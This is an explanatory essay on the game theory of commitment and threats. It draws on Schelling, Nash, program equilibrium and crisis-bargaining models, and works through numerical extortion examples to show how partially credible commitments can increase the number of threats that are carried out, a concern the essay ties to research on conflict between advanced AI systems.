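# Whether more credible commitments can worsen conflict

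## What does it mean for a commitment to be credible?

In the study of bargaining, a commitment is an act that binds an actor to a later choice by removing the alternatives or making them less attractive. Companies commit themselves by signing contracts, and governments by stationing troops on an ally's soil. Economists and political scientists have studied commitments since at least the 1950s because a commitment changes what other people expect and therefore what they do. Commitments can support trades and peace settlements, but they can also support threats, where their effects are harder to judge.

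Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down a shop unless the shopkeeper pays. The shopkeeper may doubt the threat, because the extortionist could go to prison for arson and would get no money from a burnt shop. The extortionist could bind himself more reliably by, say, using an accomplice who will set the fire unless the money arrives and whom nobody can call off. The shopkeeper then has more reason to believe the threat and pay, so a fire at this shop becomes less likely. But a threat that works is also worth making more often. The extortionist may threaten shops he would otherwise have left alone, and if his arrangement is good but imperfect, some owners will still refuse and some of those will lose their shops. Whether the town ends up with more fires or fewer depends on which effect is larger.

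Ordinary law keeps most commitment devices out of an extortionist's reach. Leskelä remarks in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that a kidnapper could hardly find a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages if nobody pays. The law gives traders a commitment ability (how reliably an actor can bind itself and have others know it) that it withholds from extortionists. The question is what happens when that ability grows for everyone, or for those who would misuse it.

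### Threats, promises and the power to bind oneself

A threat is an announcement that an actor will harm a target unless the target complies. A promise is an announcement that the actor will benefit or spare the other party if it complies. Credibility is the degree to which others believe the actor will carry out the threat or promise. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, observes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails and a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds. In both cases, the maker has to follow through after the announcement has had its effect on the other party, by which time the maker would rather not do so.

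An extortionist needs to make both a threat and a promise, because the shopkeeper has to believe that refusing will bring a fire and that paying will prevent one. If the extortionist would burn the shop anyway, the shopkeeper gains nothing by paying. Promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly keep silent, but neither can find a way to make that silence binding.

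Schelling's essay is the usual starting point for the theory of commitment. Its central claim is that, paradoxically, the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he would walk away and must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

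The bet works only if the seller sees it and cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet would then have shifted the negotiation to the seller and the third party without settling it.

Some threats need no such device. A country that says it will fight if attacked is usually announcing what it would do anyway. A threat is harder to make credible when carrying it out would hurt both sides, because whoever makes it has no reason to follow through, before or after the other side refuses. Examples include the arson, a strike over a few cents an hour, and massive retaliation for a small encroachment.

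### The one-shot threat game

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, models the problem as a game that two players play once. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If he does, the target decides whether to give in. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat or drop it. The first three rows below use Clifton's payoffs, and the fourth assumes that dropping the threat leaves neither side worse off.

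| How the game ends | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener carries it out | −10 | −2 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. At the last decision, the target has already refused. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 2 worse off than dropping it and could not change the refusal, so he drops it. One step earlier, the target can foresee this. Giving in would leave the target 5 worse off than refusing, so the target refuses. At the first step, the threatener can foresee the refusal and so knows that a threat will gain him nothing.

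This solution is what game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing plans while the other's plan stays the same. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this must also be true from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Suppose the threatener plans to threaten and to burn the shop after a refusal, and the target plans to pay. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not subgame perfect, because the threatener would not burn the shop if the target refused.

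Commitment changes the threatener's last decision, which is whether to carry out the threat if the target refuses. He might remove the option of backing down, or make backing down worse for himself, for instance by staking something worth 3 to him that he loses if he does. With that stake, he would lose 3 by backing down and 2 by carrying out the threat, so he would carry it out. The target would now lose 5 by paying and 10 by refusing, so the target pays. The threatener gains 5 without having to act. Because the 5 only moves from one player to the other, the two together are no poorer than if nobody had made a threat.

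The agenda's section on credibility, in the version the Effective Altruism Foundation posted in December 2019, lists three ways a threat can be credible despite the backward induction argument. A threatener who deals with others repeatedly can build a record of carrying out threats. People also often punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes a split of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing, and responders commonly reject unfair offers that a purely self-interested player would accept. Finally, a threatener can commit in advance, in the way just described. Backward induction assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table and meet once, so a real shopkeeper would be unwise to rely on it completely.

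### How actors make themselves believed

Schelling and Slantchev between them describe four main ways to make a threat or promise believable.

- An actor can remove its own options, as Cortés did when he beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat.
- It can stake its reputation, so that backing down in one dispute would weaken it in all the later ones.
- It can delegate the decision to an agent who does not bear the cost of acting; an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a name to keep up in future claims.
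- It can automate the response, as with the "doomsday device" in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which answers a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil without any human decision.

Slantchev gives a numerical example of the first of these. Two sides in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. When neither side can commit, each escalates a fifth of the time in the equilibrium that Slantchev thinks most reasonable. They clash with a probability of 4%, and each loses 0.2 on average. If one side instead goes first and visibly destroys its own ability to hold back, the other does best to yield, so the first gains 1 and the chance of a clash falls to zero.

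That result depends on a commitment that is certain, visible and made by only one side. Actual devices only approximate these conditions. Slantchev notes that an automatic system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a falling satellite. He also notes that delegation fails if the opponent does not believe in it. For example, a leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to accept that Congress can bind an American president. Schelling writes that neither side can be quite sure how strong a commitment is, and he finds it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making one.

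The credibility of an attempted commitment can be measured by its binding probability, *q*, the chance that it holds when a target tests it. Perfect commitment is the idealised case in which *q* equals 1 and everyone knows it. Commitment is partial when *q* is between 0 and 1, as it is in nearly all real cases.

### Four quantities that can move apart

The claim that better commitment makes conflict "worse" could mean several things. It could mean that people make more threats, that targets refuse a larger share of them, or that threateners carry out more threats after a refusal, which harms both sides. It could also mean that the total loss is larger. This is the sum of what all parties lose compared with no threat, with payments between them canceling out.

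A hypothetical town shows how far these can diverge. The table covers three assumed levels of binding probability for the town's extortionists and uses Clifton's payoffs. Each carried-out threat destroys 12 units of value (10 for the shopkeeper and 2 for the extortionist), while a payment only moves 5 units from the shopkeeper to the extortionist. The numbers of threats and refusals are illustrative assumptions.

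| Binding probability | Threats made | Refused | Carried out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 15 | 180 |
| Close to 1 | 90 | 3 (3%) | 3 | 36 |

Between the first row and the second, shopkeepers refuse a smaller share of threats, yet fires rise from 2 to 15 because the extortionists make six times as many threats and follow through more often. Between the second row and the third, threats rise by half while fires fall to 3, so counting only threats and counting only fires would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the town had become more dangerous. The table shows only that a change in one column is poor evidence about the others. Explaining why the numbers might change this way is left to the models of partial commitment.

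Total loss tracks the number of fires here only because every fire destroys the same amount. Schelling observes that a threat big enough to succeed never has to be carried out, so a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. An actor with better means of commitment can therefore make larger threats believable, and the rare failure then does more damage. If each of the three fires in the last row destroyed 70 units instead of 12, the total loss would be 210, the highest of the three rows.

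Netting out payments also hides who bears the loss. Counting both payments and fire losses, the shopkeepers as a group lose 30 units in the first row, 300 in the second and 465 in the third. Near-perfect commitment is therefore the worst of the three for the shopkeepers, even though the town's total loss is much smaller than under middling commitment.

The most hopeful sentence in Schelling's essay is "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." This is persuasive for one threat against one target who understands it, and the threat game supports it. But it applies only once someone has made the threat, and it doesn't cover how many other threats would become worth making if fulfillment were more certain.

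### Where the question comes from

Schelling thought commitment was risky. He warned that a bargainer may commit to a demand that the other side is unable to meet, and that if both sides commit to incompatible positions, the result is stalemate. Threats can fail in a similar way, because the target may be too stubborn to heed the threat or may not believe it. If the threatener has already committed to carrying it out, both sides lose, since the commitment is then the only reason left to do so. Both would like to undo the commitment, but on different terms, and Schelling thought they might be unable to manage it together. He did not ask whether such failures would become more common if people in general became better able to commit.

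Clifton comes closer to asking this question. The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, concerns AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. Such systems might be able to inspect one another's workings or modify themselves, which could let them commit far more reliably than people can. Clifton acknowledges the benefits, since enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible in human societies. But Clifton also lists the main downsides of a greater ability to commit as an open question, and asks how differently societies would have fared if anyone could commit to anything, including threats.

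Clifton extends the worry to research on credible commitment, whose technical and strategic insights might make compellent threats more effective and more likely. Compellent threats, such as the extortionist's, demand that the target do something, whereas deterrent threats demand only that the target refrain from doing something. The agenda presents this effect of the research as a possibility and gives no model or estimate of it. Even if threats did become more frequent and effective, the number carried out could rise or fall, depending on how often targets still refused.

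## Would perfect commitment end the carrying out of threats?

In the simplest model, it would. As in the one-shot threat game, if a shopkeeper is certain that an extortionist will burn her shop unless she pays, she pays as long as the demand is smaller than the loss. If he demanded more, she would refuse, and he would have to set a fire that leaves him worse off. He can foresee this, so he makes only threats that succeed and never has to carry one out.

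Baliga and Sjöström (2024) make the same argument in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of armed conflict. In their model, two states dispute a territory of size 1. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and is committed to fighting if the other rejects it. If they fight, the winner takes the whole territory and both sides suffer losses. If each state would win half the time and suffer losses worth 0.1, the second state expects 0.4 from fighting, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.4. The first state offers exactly 0.4 and keeps 0.6. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, so the states do not fight.

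The result assumes that commitments bind with probability 1, that only one side can commit, that the other side sees the commitment before responding, and that each side knows what the other stands to lose. Commitment can be perfect even when the other three assumptions fail, and some of those situations are much less peaceful.

### Nash's model of mutual threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let both sides commit. Each player first chooses a threat that he must carry out if they fail to agree. The players then learn each other's threats, and each states the payoff he demands. If some feasible agreement meets both demands, each gets what he asked for. If not, both threats take effect. Nash supposes that something like an umpire enforces these commitments, since neither player would want to carry out his threat once the talks had failed.

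Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains, measured from what each would get if both threats were carried out. When the players can pay each other in money, this means splitting the gains equally. Two players who have 100 to share, and who get nothing if they disagree, therefore receive 50 each. Suppose the first player commits to a threat that would cost him 2 and the other player 10. Compared with that outcome, agreement is worth 112 to the two together, so each gains 56, which leaves the first player with 54 and the second with 46. If the second player has an equally damaging threat, the threats cancel out and the split returns to 50 each. The threats affect only how the players divide the money, and neither player carries one out.

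The rules of the game do not guarantee this outcome, however. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when two players make binding demands at the same time, there are many Nash equilibria. In some, the demands add up to exactly what is available. But if each player would rather fight than get nothing, there is also an equilibrium in which both demand everything and go to war, because either player could avoid war only by accepting nothing.

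Nash therefore needed a further argument to single out one equilibrium. He made the players slightly unsure which agreements were feasible and studied what happened as that uncertainty shrank. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a different suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue, and they regard it as a firmer foundation for his solution. They add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting.

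Nash also derived the same solution from axioms, which are general properties that any reasonable solution should have. He had already done this in an earlier version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950). One axiom is that the players leave no possible gain unused, so this derivation assumes an efficient settlement and cannot explain why the players would reach one.

### Commitments made in sequence

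A clash is easier to avoid if the parties commit one after another, because the later ones can see the earlier commitments. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies commitments that are absolutely binding, cover every situation that could arise, and are made in a fixed order. In one of its examples, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

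| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If the row player moves first and nobody can commit, she plays top, the column player's best response is left, and each gets 2. But suppose the column player can first commit to playing right if she plays top and left if she plays bottom. She would now get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so she plays bottom, he gets 3, and the outcome in which both get 0 never occurs.

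Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first never hurts a player in a two-player game where players can commit to responses in this way. It can hurt if players can commit only to a fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a player who visibly commits to rock will lose. Committing first can also hurt when there are three players. In one of their examples, two of the three players have identical interests, and one of these two gets 1 if he commits first but 2 if his ally commits first and he commits last.

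In the extortion case, whether the shopkeeper pays depends on who commits first. She pays if the extortionist binds himself first, but if she first binds herself never to pay, and he sees this, he leaves her alone. Neither case ends in a fire, because whoever commits last can see which choice would lead to one and has good reason to avoid it.

A party can also commit early to influence another party's later commitment. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the sealed letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Suppose an enemy is certain to learn what the letters say and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was meant to deter, but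 forbidding it would leave the country exposed. Both sides therefore have reason to commit first, and if both hurry, each may commit before seeing the other's commitment.

### Commitments made at the same time

Schelling described this danger with two people who bargain over a sale by letter. Each letter binds its writer once signed, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible terms and lose the sale. Neither can change their terms to save it, because both commitments are perfectly binding.

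Extending Slantchev's crisis example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the extension, both sides simultaneously decide whether to destroy their own ability to hold back. If only one does, the other yields, as before. If both do, they are certain to clash and each loses 5. If neither does, they play the original game, which has a 4% chance of a clash.

In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each commits about 23% of the time. The overall chance of a clash rises to about 7.7%, and each side's average loss nearly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.38. There are also two equilibria in which exactly one side commits and no clash follows, but the two sides would need some way to know which one will commit. In a 2008 model of bargaining with costly commitments, the economists Ellingsen and Miettinen likewise found that conflict can remain very likely when commitments never fail.

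### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Both bargainers in Schelling's example would have been safe if each letter had included a clause cancelling it if the two letters clashed. A conditional commitment works similarly, since its content depends on what the other party has committed to. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz took this idea further in his 2004 work on program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and then chooses an action for its owner.

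He applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect. But if both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, the programs match and both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so this pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium.

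Mutual cooperation isn't the only equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to submit the same, and both get 1. The cooperative equilibrium is also fragile, because the programs compare text and not behaviour. Harrenstein and colleagues explain that no general method can decide whether two differently written commitments are equivalent. Two players who both want to cooperate could therefore end up defecting because they formatted their programs differently. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes in its agenda that if two robots play the game by pressing buttons, each also needs to know that the other's program controls the finger that presses the button.

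In 2010, Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, which applies to any two-player game. ("Folk theorem" is the usual name for a result that shows a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.) Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest to which the other can hold him. Conditional commitments can support every feasible combination of payoffs in which both players get at least their own minimum.

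In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can always guarantee at least 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers both full cooperation and full defection. It also covers lopsided arrangements between the two, such as one in which the first player defects half the time while the second always cooperates. The first then averages 3.5 and the second 1.5, which is still more than the second would get if the arrangement collapsed.

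The theorem even allows outcomes in which threats are carried out. In Clifton's threat game, the target can always limit its loss to 5 by paying, and the threatener can always avoid a loss by making no threat. Peace satisfies the theorem's conditions, and so does an outcome in which the target always pays. But so does a mixture in which the threatener carries out the threat a fifth of the time, collects a payment another fifth of the time and otherwise does nothing. The target would lose 3 on average and the threatener would gain 0.6. Other arrangements would make both better off, but neither player could bring one about by changing only its own commitment. Such a wasteful equilibrium may be unlikely, since the players would have every reason to look for a better one, but perfect conditional commitment doesn't rule it out.

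Conditional commitments make efficient outcomes possible, but the players still have to settle on one. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda considers two players who could each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. Each could instead commit to carrying it out only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize. Many splits would leave both better off than if both carried out their threats. If the players use the same rule to choose a split, they avoid conflict. If they use different rules, or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, they may commit to different splits and carry out their threats. The agenda suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure, such as taking turns making offers. Another response is to use safe Pareto improvements, which aim to leave every party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out.

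Commitments made simultaneously can also contradict each other. Harrenstein and colleagues describe a row player who commits to playing top if the column player plays left and bottom otherwise, while the column player commits to playing right if the row player plays top and left otherwise. No pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid such contradictions by assuming that the players commit in order, and Tennenholtz avoids them by having the programs compare one another's text.

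### Private information

So far we have assumed that each party knows what the other would lose. A threatener who doesn't know what the target would lose may choose a demand that he expects some targets to refuse.

Baliga and Sjöström show how this happens when one state issues an ultimatum without knowing how costly war would be for the other. Suppose again that each side would win half the time and that war would cost the first state 0.1. There is an 80% chance that war would cost the second state 0.3 and a 20% chance that it would cost 0.05. The first state has two sensible offers.

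| Share offered | Who accepts | Chance of war | First state's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Both kinds of opponent | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | Only the one with the high cost of war | 20% | 0.72 |

The lower offer is better for the first state, even though it leads to war a fifth of the time. The first state is certain to fight if the other refuses, and the other knows this. War still occurs because the first state gains more from the many opponents who accept the lower offer than it loses by fighting the few who refuse. With these numbers, it would choose the safe offer only if the chance of a high-cost opponent were below 37.5%.

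When the uncertainty is only about the costs of war, a mediator could prevent war by proposing that each state receive a share equal to its chance of winning. Both would accept, since war would give each the same share on average, less the cost of fighting. But in this example the mediator's proposal gives the first state 0.5, compared with 0.72 from the ultimatum, so a state that can issue an ultimatum has little reason to call in a mediator.

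*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) proves that a state can gain from being more willing to fight only if bargaining sometimes leads to war. The result covers every bargaining procedure that ends in either war or a voluntary settlement. If a procedure always avoids war, a state with a low cost of war must expect the same settlement as one with a high cost. Otherwise, the high-cost state would imitate the low-cost one, since it could do so without risking war.

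Uncertainty about military strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that two states are dividing something worth 1, that the strongest version of each would expect to win 70% of the time against an opponent of unknown strength, and that war would cost each side 0.1. The strongest version would then reject any settlement worth less than 0.6. Weaker versions can claim to be the strongest, so a procedure that never leads to war must give every version of each state at least 0.6. The two shares would add up to at least 1.2, which is more than the total available, so no such procedure is possible.

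According to Fey and Ramsay, some procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if and only if the combined costs of war are at least as high as a certain threshold. To find the threshold, they add together the chance of winning that each state's strongest version expects, then subtract 1. In the example, the threshold is 0.4 and the combined costs are only 0.2. Guaranteed peace would become possible if war cost each side 0.2, or if an outside party added a subsidy of 0.2 to the settlement.

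Fey and Ramsay assume that either state can reject a settlement at any stage, so their result doesn't show what would happen under perfect commitment. Baliga and Sjöström consider treaties that are fully binding once signed. In their model, only one state's strength is unknown, and both states can still refuse to sign. War remains possible because an enforceable treaty doesn't remove a weak state's reason to claim that it is strong. Suppose the state whose strength is unknown has a 20% chance of being strong. It would win 80% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, and war would cost the two sides 0.2 in total. By their formula, the chance of war is then at least 11% under any bargaining procedure.

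These results assume that a state knows its strength when it negotiates but cannot prove it. If it could prove its strength, that information would no longer be private. Baliga and Sjöström also note that if a state signed before learning its strength, the agreement would no longer have to offer it at least what it could win in a war at its actual strength. A strong state could then be held to a bargain it would have refused had it known its strength.

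### Extortion without carried-out threats

Even when perfect commitment prevents every fire, the shopkeepers may be worse off. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, one player has a coin that she can give to a second player, who can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without commitment, she keeps the coin because his threat to start the war is not credible. If he can first commit to starting the war unless he receives the coin, she hands it over. The players' combined loss is zero, but she no longer has the coin and will presumably lose the next one too.

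Harrenstein and colleagues prove that extortion of this kind need not waste anything. If a threatener can force one outcome but another would be better for everyone, he can keep the same threats and promise the better outcome instead, and the others will still comply. This avoids waste, but it does not help the target keep more of what the threatener wants to take.

Extortion can also undermine arrangements that people set up to protect themselves. Landis and Schwartzbach study smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically and that their creators cannot control after deployment. They examined two proposed escrow schemes, which hold deposits from a buyer and a seller until their trade is complete. In one, the seller could use a self-executing commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that had actually arrived, and the buyer would lose the deposit.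 The other scheme was designed for the same purpose but was immune to this extortion.

### When the limit is peaceful

Perfect commitment is enough to prevent carried-out threats when all of these conditions hold:

- Only one party can commit, or the parties commit in a known order and each sees the earlier commitments before making its own.
- Each threatener is bound to spare a target that complies as well as to harm one that refuses.
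- Everyone knows what each party would lose by complying and by refusing, and what carrying out the threat would cost the threatener.
- Each party acts to keep its own losses as small as possible, and is able to meet the demands it would prefer to meet.

If the parties commit at the same time, they also need a shared way of choosing compatible commitments. If they are unsure how much the others would lose from conflict, they can still guarantee peace, but only through a procedure that doesn't reward a party for seeming more willing to fight. If they are unsure of one another's strength and either can refuse a settlement, no procedure can guarantee peace unless conflict would cause large enough losses.

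## How can a partial gain in credibility lead to more threats being carried out?

Even where perfectly credible commitments would stop threats from being carried out, a partial gain in credibility could at first lead to more threats being carried out. Clifton raises this possibility for advanced AI systems in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. More credible commitments could embolden actors to commit to threats more often, which could increase the overall losses from conflict. Clifton adds that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this, but does not describe the models. A short calculation shows how it could happen.

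If threateners carry out refused threats only when their commitments bind, the number of threats carried out equals the number made, times the share that targets refuse, times *q*, the probability that a commitment binds. When *q* rises, threats become more worthwhile, so people make more of them, and threateners become more likely to follow through after a refusal. But refusing also becomes more dangerous, so targets refuse a smaller share. The total rises if the combined growth in threats and follow-through is proportionally larger than the fall in the share refused.

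In the hypothetical town from earlier, fires rose and then fell as *q* grew, but the numbers of threats and refusals were assumptions. The next step is to see whether the same pattern arises when threateners and targets each do what is best for themselves.

### A worked example

The following illustration does not come from the literature. A threatener demands that a shopkeeper stop selling a rival's goods. Conceding would cost her *x*, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10 and is known only to her. The threatener may find this cost hard to guess, because it can depend on more than the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion works, points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats.

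The other numbers are known to both sides:

- The threatener gains 4 if the shopkeeper concedes.
- If she refuses and his commitment holds, he burns the shop, which costs her 10 and him 4.
- If she refuses and his commitment fails, he drops the threat and neither loses anything further.
- Making the threat costs him 0.16, whatever happens next.

She can trust him to spare her shop if she concedes, because burning it then would leave him 4 worse off.

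A shopkeeper who refuses expects to lose 10*q*, so she concedes if *x* is less than 10*q*. A share *q* of shopkeepers concede and 1 − *q* refuse. The threatener burns a share *q* of the refusers' shops, so a share *q*(1 − *q*) of all threats end in a fire.

The threatener's average gain is 4*q* from concessions, minus 4*q*(1 − *q*) from fires, minus 0.16 for making the threat. This simplifies to 4*q*² − 0.16, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.2. Below that level he makes no threats, so there are no fires. The table shows averages for each potential threat.

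| Binding probability | Shopkeepers who concede | Threats that end in a fire | Threatener's gain | Shopkeepers' loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No threats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just above 0.2 | 20% | 16% | 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 21% | 0.20 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.84 | 3.75 | 2.91 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 16% | 2.40 | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 3.84 | 5.00 | 1.16 |

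Fires become more common in two ways. First, the threatener starts making threats when *q* reaches 0.2, and 16% of them end in a fire, where previously there were no fires. Second, that proportion keeps rising until *q* reaches 0.5, even though shopkeepers concede more often. Going from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, makes follow-through 50% more likely but reduces refusals only from 80% to 70%. Above 0.5, the proportion falls. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 makes follow-through only 12.5% more likely but halves refusals from 20% to 10%, so the proportion of threats that end in a fire drops from 16% to 9%.

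The sudden jump at 0.2 occurs because every threatener in the example faces the same costs. Suppose instead that the cost of making a threat is spread evenly between 0 and 4 across threateners. The share who find it worthwhile is then *q*², and fires occur in *q*³(1 − *q*) of all the cases in which someone could make a threat. The frequency of fires rises smoothly from zero, peaks at about 10.5% when *q* is 0.75, and falls back to zero at *q* = 1. The peak comes at a higher *q* than before because more people make threats as commitment improves. So where many people are close to finding threats worthwhile, commitment might have to become very reliable before further improvement reduces the number of fires.

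A higher cost of carrying out threats can produce a different pattern. If burning a shop cost the threatener 8 instead of 4, and every threat still cost 0.16 to make, he would make no threats until *q* reached about 0.54. The gain in commitment that first made threats worthwhile would raise fires from 0 to about 25% of threats, and further gains would reduce them.

### Who loses, and how much

In the original example, the total loss once threats begin is 10*q* − 9*q*² + 0.16. It comes from fires, in which the two sides together lose 14; from concessions, in which the shopkeeper loses *x* but the threatener gains only 4; and from the threat itself, which adds 0.16.

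The total loss peaks at about 2.94 when *q* is near 0.56, slightly above the value at which the proportion of fires peaks. Near *q* = 0.5, each shopkeeper who switches from refusing to conceding gives up about 5 and the threatener gains 4, so concessions are wasteful too. Over a short range of *q*, this added waste is greater than the loss avoided through the small fall in fires.

Threats begin at *q* = 0.2, where the two sides' total loss is 1.80. The loss is lower at *q* = 1, at 1.16, but *q* would have to rise above about 0.91 before the loss fell below 1.80. Raising *q* from 0.2 to only 0.5 or 0.8 would therefore leave the two sides worse off overall than not raising it. No level of commitment above 0.2 does as well as a level below it, where nobody makes threats.

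Shopkeepers' average loss is 10*q* − 5*q*², which rises with *q* and reaches 5 at *q* = 1. Whatever the particular numbers, a rise in *q* can increase a shopkeeper's loss but never reduce it. Each shopkeeper facing a threat chooses the smaller of two losses, *x* from conceding or 10*q* from refusing, and a rise in *q* increases only the loss from refusing.

The threatener, by contrast, gains whenever his own commitment becomes more credible. As his credibility rises from 0.2 to 0.56, his average gain grows from zero to about 1.1, while the total loss grows from 1.80 to 2.94. He would therefore have reason to buy commitment devices, if they were for sale, even in the range where they do the most damage.

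### Smaller threats and better-informed threateners

Fires stop at *q* = 1 only because the harm is as large as the highest possible cost of conceding. If the threatener could do only 4 worth of damage, at a cost to himself of 1, the 60% of shopkeepers whose cost of conceding is above 4 would refuse even if the threat were certain to be carried out.

Threats now become worthwhile at a *q* of about 0.23, when about 21% of them end in damage. That share rises continuously to 60% at *q* = 1. The total loss also rises throughout, from about 0.88 to 2.36, and perfect commitment is the worst case for everyone except the threatener. He accepts the failures because he gains an average of 1.6 per threat from the 40% of targets who concede and loses only 0.6 by carrying out his threats against the other 60%.

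A larger threat has the opposite effect on the number of fires. If the harm were 20 and the threatener's cost of inflicting it were still 4, every shopkeeper would concede once *q* reached 0.5. Fires would peak at 12.5% of threats when *q* was 0.25. That is half the peak in the original example, although each fire would do nearly twice as much damage. Threats would also begin at a much lower *q*, about 0.04. The reliability a commitment needs to keep the peace therefore depends on how much harm it threatens relative to what the most reluctant target would lose by conceding.

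None of these fires would occur if the threatener knew what conceding would cost each shopkeeper, because he would threaten only those who were going to concede. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, for example, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob cares only about the money and both know it, he pays if the chance that she would press the button exceeds 10%. She therefore makes the threat only when the chance is above 10%, and she never has to carry it out.

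This is the same kind of private information that led one state to issue a risky ultimatum in the model of Baliga and Sjöström. The arithmetic applies only when this information is private. If the threatener is fully informed, a rise in *q* increases the number of successful threats, but none are carried out. Shopkeepers still lose more as *q* rises. In the original example, their average loss would be 5*q*², which reaches the same 5 at *q* = 1. Studying extortion inside criminal organisations, Garoupa (1997) similarly finds that the boss's information can determine whether his threats are credible, and that when they are, he can take everything his subordinates earn beyond what they need to stay.

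### Believing a threat and being bound by it

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know how likely the threatener's commitment is to hold. In practice, targets may misjudge this probability. Their belief determines how many of them refuse, and the actual probability determines how many refusals end in a fire. If shopkeepers believe the probability is *b* and it is actually *q*, the proportion of threats that end in a fire is *q*(1 − *b*).

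Suppose both are 0.5 at first, so that 25% of threats end in a fire.

- If *q* rises to 0.8 and shopkeepers do not notice, fires rise to 40%.
- If only the belief rises to 0.8, fires fall to 10%.
- If both rise to 0.8, fires fall to 16%, as in the table.

A commitment that nobody knows about is therefore the most dangerous kind a threatener can acquire. It also hurts him, because he burns more shops without persuading more people to concede. In the example, an unseen rise to 0.8 cuts his average gain from 0.84 to 0.24, and beyond 0.92 he would do better to stop making threats. He has good reason to publicise any commitment he makes, but publicity can still fail. Leskelä mentions Soviet nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger, and about which the Soviet government told outsiders little. That secrecy lost much of the system's deterrent value without making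 it any less dangerous.

The threatener would gain most if people believed in his commitment and it did not bind him. A rise in belief alone reduces fires from threats he was already making, but it can also lead him to make new ones. If *q* and *b* are both 0.1, threats aren't worthwhile, so he makes none and there are no fires. If *b* rises to 0.3 while *q* stays at 0.1, threats become profitable, and 7% of them end in a fire.

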